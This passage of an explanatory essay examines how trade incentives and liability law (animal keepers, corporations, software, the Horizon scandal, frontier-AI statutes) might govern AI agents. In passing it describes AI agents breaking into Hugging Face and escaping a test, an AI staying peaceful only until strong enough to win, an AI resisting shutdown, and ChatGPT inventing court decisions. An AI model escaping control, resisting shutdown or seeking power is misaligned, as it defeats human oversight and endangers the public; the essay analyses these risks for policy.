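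Another objection is that rights would help an AI become dangerous, since it could save its earnings and buy weapons or computing power. The worst result would be a moderately powerful system that stayed peaceful only until it was strong enough to win easily. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving its own abilities without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how it uses computing power. Once an AI has property, a court can fine it for breaking these rules. They would also deny AI systems any right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private. People might find it hard to withdraw rights once AI systems had become part of everyday business, but Salib and Goldstein expect that a frightening incident would unite them to do it. However, an AI that expects people to cancel its rights after a scare has less reason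 to rely on those rights.

The evidence that trade brings peace comes from dealings among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded. In an experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All these groups shared human needs and fears, so the studies provide little evidence about bargains with an AI system that might not have them.

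### What AI now lacks

People who use AI today do have a lasting partner in the company that supplies it. OpenAI and Anthropic have reputations to protect, hope to serve the same customers for years, and can remember what they promised. Courts can add to these companies' incentive to behave well by making them pay for harm. But that incentive affects a model only as far as the company can control the model, just as Andersen's reputation only partly restrained its Houston partners.

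The model itself lacks the lasting identity of a firm. Thousands of copies may run at once, and the operator can start or stop any of them. If one copy cheats a customer, punishing it after it has stopped running would deter nothing, and it is unclear whether the other copies or the next version should be held responsible. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems, but suggest that copies with the same goals would act as a single player if they could coordinate.

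A model also cannot own money, so it has none to lose. Its earnings go to the company or the customer. Shutdown or retraining might count as a loss to a system with goals, but Salib and Goldstein argue that a system that expects these however it behaves has no reason to behave well to avoid them.

Memory is the easiest of the missing conditions to supply. Some AI products already keep notes between conversations, and developers could give an agent a full record of its dealings. But the operator can edit that record, and testers routinely give models invented scenarios. A model therefore has less reason to believe that people kept an earlier promise than a merchant who could remember whether the villagers had paid, and less reason to believe that the present offer is real.

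A model's future is also short. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT. A model that knows its retirement date is like the merchants on their last voyage. If the model cared about something that would outlast it, an asset it could pass on might solve the problem, as selling the name does for the garage owner. No such arrangement is in general use.

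Finally, people and AI systems are not roughly equal in strength. At present people are stronger because they can usually switch a system off, although control can fail for a time, as it did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Today's AI is therefore more like the ox than the foreign merchant, and its owners have little need to bargain with it. If the imbalance reversed, the AI would have little need to bargain with them. The incentive to cooperate would matter most in the period between, and nobody knows how long that would last. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be long, since even a very capable AI would lose something in a conflict. But a system that can be copied within hours could gain strength much faster than any company or state has, which would shorten the period.

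## Legal responsibility when the agent does harm

The law can make an agent tolerable by making somebody who can prevent its harm pay for it. An ox can't be sued and has no reputation to protect, but if its owner has to pay for the crops it tramples, he has a reason to mend his fence. Courts can also punish the agent itself, as they punish a thief or a company, but punishment deters only an agent that has something to lose and can foresee losing it. Making the owner pay requires neither of these from the ox, and a court can order it without knowing how the ox saw the field.

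### Animals and their keepers

For centuries, English courts divided animals into wild and tame kinds. The keeper of a tiger had to pay for any harm it did, however carefully he had kept it. This is called strict liability, or legal responsibility for harm without proof of fault. The keeper of a dog or a horse was strictly liable only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone before. Otherwise, the victim usually had to prove that the keeper had been careless.

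The character of an individual wild animal made no difference to liability. In a 1957 case, a small dog ran barking at a circus elephant called Bullu, who went after it, knocked over a booth and injured the woman inside. The judge accepted that Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants counted as wild animals.

In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced these rules but kept the division. It defines a dangerous species as one that is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and whose adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. The keeper is liable for any damage such an animal does, with a few exceptions, such as when the victim was entirely at fault or had accepted the risk. *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them*, a guide by barristers at Exchange Chambers, contrasts a zoo visitor injured by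 an escaped lion, who can use this rule, with a dog walker trampled by sheep, who cannot. Domestication abroad does not count, so in 1980 a court treated a camel as a dangerous animal.

For other species, the keeper is strictly liable only if three conditions are met. The damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause or that was likely to be severe. That likelihood must come from a characteristic that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances. And the keeper must have known about that characteristic. Judges have struggled with this rule, and Deka Chambers (2021) quotes one who called it "oracular and opaque" and another who called its drafting "grotesque".

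In 1996 something scared several horses in a field in Devon. They broke out, and one collided with a car and badly injured the driver. In 2003 the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that the keepers were liable, although they had not been careless, because terrified horses do charge through fences even though horses normally do not.

The law uses an animal's species as a substitute for knowledge of the individual animal. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, so a court can ask what is normal for a dog, and owners are liable mainly for harm caused by traits that make their dog unusual. The public accepts the rest of the risk. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about a tiger, so its keeper bears the whole risk from the start.

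### Corporations and what they can pay

Courts can make a corporation pay because it owns property, and it generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Courts can also punish a corporation. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to crimes connected with its emissions cheating and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. A judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, one of its managers, to seven years in prison.

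Other cases are less reassuring. In 2018, equipment owned by the Californian electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric started a wildfire that destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison. It had already filed for bankruptcy in 2019, expecting more than $30 billion in claims from this and other fires. Under the settlement, it promised victims a $13.5 billion fund, half of it in its own shares.

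Shareholders were not liable for the remainder. Under limited liability, they can lose what they paid for their shares but no more. This encourages people to invest in businesses they do not run, but also means that a company can cause more harm than anyone has to pay for. A person or company with too few assets to pay damages is called judgment-proof.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses no more than if he had caused $30,000 of damage, so the threat of liability stops growing once the possible harm exceeds his assets.

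Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

x + p(x)ℓ

If a company has assets y, smaller than ℓ, and simply wants to keep its expected costs low, strict liability leads it to minimise

x + p(x)y

Suppose a power company could buy a safety system for $5 million that would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The system would reduce expected harm by 0.5 per cent of $2 billion, or $10 million, so it is worth buying. But if the company has only $100 million, the system reduces its own expected loss by just $0.5 million.

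The negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, gives a stronger incentive. If courts regard the safety system as reasonable care, a company that buys it is not liable and avoids the full 1 per cent chance of losing its assets. The table shows the expected saving from the $5 million system under each rule.

| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the company buy the system? |
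|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | Under neither rule |
| $700 million | $3.5 million | $7 million | Only under negligence |
| $1.5 billion | $7.5 million | $15 million | Under both rules |

A court can apply the negligence rule properly only if it knows what reasonable care is. The rule also does nothing to discourage careful companies from dangerous activities, because they do not pay for the accidents that still happen. Shavell's example is a utility that builds a nuclear plant only because it could never pay for the worst accident.

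Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem of people who cause more harm than they can pay for, because they may reasonably decide not to buy it. If a man with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000 of damage, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that his victims would otherwise bear.

### Software and its contracts

Software companies have long limited their responsibility through contracts. A typical licence provides the program "as is" and caps what the seller will pay if it fails, often at about the price of the product. After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta said it had lost about $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of its claims to go ahead, including one for gross negligence.

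The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will prevent manufacturers from using contract clauses to exclude or limit their liability to many people injured by defective software. Since 1985 European manufacturers have been liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, but it was unclear whether this covered software. The new directive explicitly includes it. The directive applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to bring in the national laws it requires, so in early October 2026 it does not yet cover any product.

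Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally covered products marketed after 9 December, while the old directive covered those marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the new directive's date to 8 December, and the correction appeared in the EU's official journal in May 2026.

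Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers also remain responsible for faults caused by later software updates under their control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they get help with this proof when nobody outside the company can examine the program. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

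These rules have gaps that matter for AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to private property or data. If an AI agent sends a company's money to a fraudster, the company cannot claim under the directive. Free software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. AI developers might use this defence whenever a model groups cases in a way that no existing test would have revealed, although member states may keep or introduce laws that exclude it for certain products.

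### The Horizon prosecutions

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts trust software and blame its users. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or fraud in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

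In December 2019, after several hundred sub-postmasters sued, a High Court judge found that Horizon contained errors that could cause such shortfalls. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more.

A legal presumption had made the convictions easier to obtain. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. After Parliament repealed that requirement, the courts again presumed that a computer was reliable without evidence to the contrary. Defendants had to find that evidence, but the records of Horizon's faults belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

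The presumption also involves a mistake about probability. Suppose a system processes 10 million transactions a day and wrongly creates a shortfall in one of them. It is right 99.99999 per cent of the time, but it creates 365 false shortfalls a year. If clerks steal 100 times a year, the software causes more than three in four unexplained shortfalls. A random transaction is almost certainly correct, but that doesn't make a missing sum probably theft, because the system's errors are all among the shortfalls.

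In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption, but by the end of that year the government had not changed it. The police were investigating people involved in the prosecutions but had not yet charged anyone. Under the European directive, by contrast, a victim who cannot see inside a complex product may benefit from a presumption against its manufacturer. The directive covers compensation claims, so it would not help a criminal defendant.

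Horizon was ordinary software, with source code that engineers could read and faults that some of them knew about. Sub-postmasters could do little to prevent its errors but suffered the consequences, while the organisations that could have prevented the errors did not. A company that blames an employee for an AI agent's actions could repeat this mistake, with even less evidence available to the employee.

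### Markets

No one is legally responsible for a market as a whole. If a canner rebuilds his factory because of a misleading tin price, he has no one to sue unless someone rigged the price. The law instead regulates the conduct of people who trade in markets.

After the flash crash of 2010, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with trying to move prices by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and received a year of home detention in 2020. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. Knight Capital paid its $12 million fine for lacking the controls that brokers must have, and the SEC did not need to show who was responsible for the state of the market that morning. Punishing specific violations in this way leaves many losses uncompensated. People accept that partly because most price movements hurt some traders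 and help others, whereas an AI agent that deletes a hospital's records causes harm with no matching gain.

### Why courts cannot punish an AI agent

An AI system owns nothing, and no court recognises it as someone who can be sued. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the company to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

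*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines how far the law and economics of human agents can help with AI agents. Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and company directors. It relies on rewards, penalties, supervision, and the power to dismiss an agent who misbehaves.

Rewards and penalties work on people because they care about money and freedom. An AI agent does not care about either by default, and Kolt doubts that developers should try to change this. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown. Kolt adds that penalties often address the wrong problem. A disloyal company director knows what the shareholders want and does something else, whereas an AI agent in an unfamiliar situation may be unable to do the job.

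AI agents are hard to supervise because of the speed and scale at which they work. People also hire an expert agent partly because they can't judge the work themselves. Developers could use other AI agents as supervisors, but these may have the same faults. Kolt also points out that AI agents have a considerable advantage over human agents, because developers can build them to record everything they do. Good records would have helped the sub-postmasters if they had been allowed to see them.

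### Who should pay instead

Since the agent cannot pay damages, responsibility has to fall on people and companies. Kolt describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. If the agent sold thousands of unsafe toys, three parties could be responsible: the company that trained the model, the company that built the shopping agent from it, and the user, who gave the instruction and never looked at what was on sale. Each could blame the others or the agent's independence.

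Copying the rules for human agents could make this worse. An employer is more likely to be liable for a worker's wrongs the more closely he controls the work, so the same rule would let companies reduce their liability by controlling their AI agents less. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the toy example, the company that built the shopping agent could probably have blocked the sale of untested products more cheaply than anyone else, and it could probably pay more compensation than the user.

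Kolt also finds a useful model in the rule that an employer is liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, which may leave victims without compensation when an AI behaves in a way that no one predicted. The principle that specialists must meet a higher standard than generalists could also lead wealthy developers to avoid building specialised medical or legal agents, leaving them to smaller firms with fewer resources for safety. Kolt uses agency law as a source of ideas and does not claim that courts can apply it directly to AI.

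Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, ask whether the law should treat an AI agent as a product or a service. Product liability is strict and can reach companies along the whole supply chain. A service provider is usually liable only for carelessness, though an employer may also have to pay for an employee's carelessness. Software has features of both, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more independent. However, a genuine agency relationship requires the agent to agree to act for someone, and a language model cannot do that, which is a reason to treat its failures as product defects.

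A 2023 case from New York shows how responsibility can fall on the user. Two lawyers filed a document that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and defended it for weeks after the court asked for copies of the decisions. The judge punished the lawyers and their firm. OpenAI bore no responsibility, because the duty to give the court accurate information belonged to the lawyers. The result was reasonable, since the lawyers could have looked up the decisions in minutes. It would be harder to justify if the user had no practical way to check.

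Responsibility becomes harder to trace when many agents work together, often with one agent directing others from different suppliers. If only the supplier of the directing agent is liable, the other suppliers have less reason to improve their agents. Courts could try to divide the harm according to each supplier's contribution, but often nobody can work out the shares, so courts may make every supplier liable for the whole amount. Suppose three suppliers contributed equally to a $3 million loss and one is bankrupt. With divided liability the victim recovers $2 million, but with joint liability she can recover the full $3 million from either of the other two, who bear the risk that another supplier can't pay.

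Gabison and Xian also suggest that courts might infer carelessness from the accident itself when a system is too opaque to examine, or might treat the use of many interacting agents as a risky activity that carries strict liability. Either approach would move the law on AI agents towards the rule for lions, but both are forecasts, because courts have decided few such cases.

### Treating AI like a dangerous animal

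In 2009 Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu suggested that the law on animals could serve as a model for the law on robots. More recently, the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that American courts should treat training and using advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that includes blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. American law has a closely related rule for keepers of wild animals.

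Strict liability suits agents whose concepts people don't share. In Bullu's case, the court did not have to find out what she thought the dog was. The victim of an AI agent would likewise not have to show which concept it had misapplied, and the court would not have to decide what a careful developer does, which developers disagree about. Strict liability also rewards safety methods that courts don't yet know about. Under negligence, a developer that already meets the accepted standard gains little from inventing a better test, but under strict liability it saves money on every accident the test prevents.

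It is less clear who the keeper of an AI would be. A zoo looks after both the lion and its cage, but one company may train a model, another may connect it to bank accounts and a third may give it instructions. Under the Animals Act, someone who loses possession of an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes one. If courts applied this rule to AI, a developer that published its model's weights might stop being responsible as soon as somebody downloaded them.

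Sorting models into species would also be difficult, because the same model can write a birthday poem and move a company's money. The danger depends mainly on the access people give it. The law might do better to attach strict liability to dangerous uses, such as controlling a power grid, than to a kind of model. That rule would still not cover a model that got into the grid without anyone's permission.

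Strict liability can discourage useful work as well as dangerous work. Suppose that doctors misdiagnose 10 patients in 100, perhaps 2 of them through carelessness, and an AI system misdiagnoses 5. If the hospital is liable for every mistake by the AI but only for careless mistakes by its doctors, it will pay less in damages by using the doctors, and more patients will receive the wrong diagnosis. Few people would lose much if strict liability led zoos to keep fewer tigers, but patients would be harmed if it led hospitals to avoid the more accurate system. Making hospitals strictly liable for their doctors' mistakes too would remove the distortion, but it would require a large change in medical law.

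The rule for tame animals, which makes keepers liable for dangerous traits they know about, may be a poor compromise for AI. A dog's owner learns of these traits by living with the dog, while an AI company has to spend money looking for them. A company that tested its model thoroughly and published the faults would therefore face more liability than one that did not look. To avoid this, the law would need to make developers liable for what a thorough test would have revealed, which again requires deciding what counts as thorough.

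### What the law requires of frontier developers

Lawmakers have not applied the rule for wild animals to AI. The main laws of 2026 on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, require them to plan for disasters and report what goes wrong.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24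 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Act also protects employees who warn about serious dangers.

The highest fine under California's 2025 Act is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the Act's main duties. The fines go to the state, and the Act gives people harmed by a model no new right to compensation, so they still have to rely on ordinary law. An earlier Californian bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's law, which is similar to the 2025 Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

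In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had also proposed rules to help people harmed by AI sue for damages, but announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing them.

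These laws give governments and courts better information, which could help a victim prove that a developer knew about a danger. But none of them requires a developer to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the disasters it has to plan for.

### Harm too large to pay for

The threat of paying damages deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Large AI companies can pay for most accidents, so ordinary liability should work fairly well for wrong medical advice or a deleted database. A large enough disaster would leave even the richest of them unable to pay. It could also kill the people owed compensation or destroy the courts that would award it.

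One remedy Shavell considers is for the government to require companies to insure against the harm they might cause. The premium would reflect the full expected harm, and a company whose activity was not worth the risk would give it up. But this leads to proper care only if insurers can observe how careful the company is. In Shavell's example, a utility worth $200 million must carry $1 billion of insurance. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility may spend less on training than it would with its own $200 million at stake.

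Insurers of AI would face this difficulty and the risk of correlated failures. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If their failures are independent, an insurer can expect to pay about $100 million every year and set its prices accordingly. If they all use the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

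Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets would shut out some that should be allowed to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000, because accidents are unlikely. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude a firm that had less but was willing to pay the $100,000. For frontier AI, the rule would also favour the largest companies. The law could make others liable, such as a parent company or major investors, if they can influence the developer. Executives can face prison even when their company has nothing left, but only if a court finds that they committed a crime.

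Weil proposes extra damages after smaller accidents, so that developers in effect pay in advance for larger ones. Suppose that an agent breaks out of a test and does $1 million of damage, and that the same fault had one chance in 1,000 of causing $100 billion. Ordinary damages would be $1 million, but the developer had imposed an expected loss of $100 million on the public. Weil would let courts add that amount when the larger harm is one that nobody could have paid for. This rule would have given developers a strong reason to prevent incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. However, it requires a court to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, and it doesn't help if the first accident is the disaster.

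The United States combines several of these methods for nuclear power. Since 1957, its law has required operators to carry insurance. After a serious accident, all operators must also contribute to a shared fund. Their liability is limited to the insurance and the fund, which together come to about $16 billion. Every plant needs a licence to run, and inspectors can order it to close before anything has gone wrong.

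Rules of this kind prevent harm directly, but as Shavell notes, their value depends on the regulator's ability to devise good ones. A court can make a keeper pay for an elephant's damage without understanding elephants, but a regulator trying to prevent accidents has to know which precautions work. Nuclear inspectors can draw that knowledge from decades of physics and engineering, but no regulator of advanced AI has it yet.
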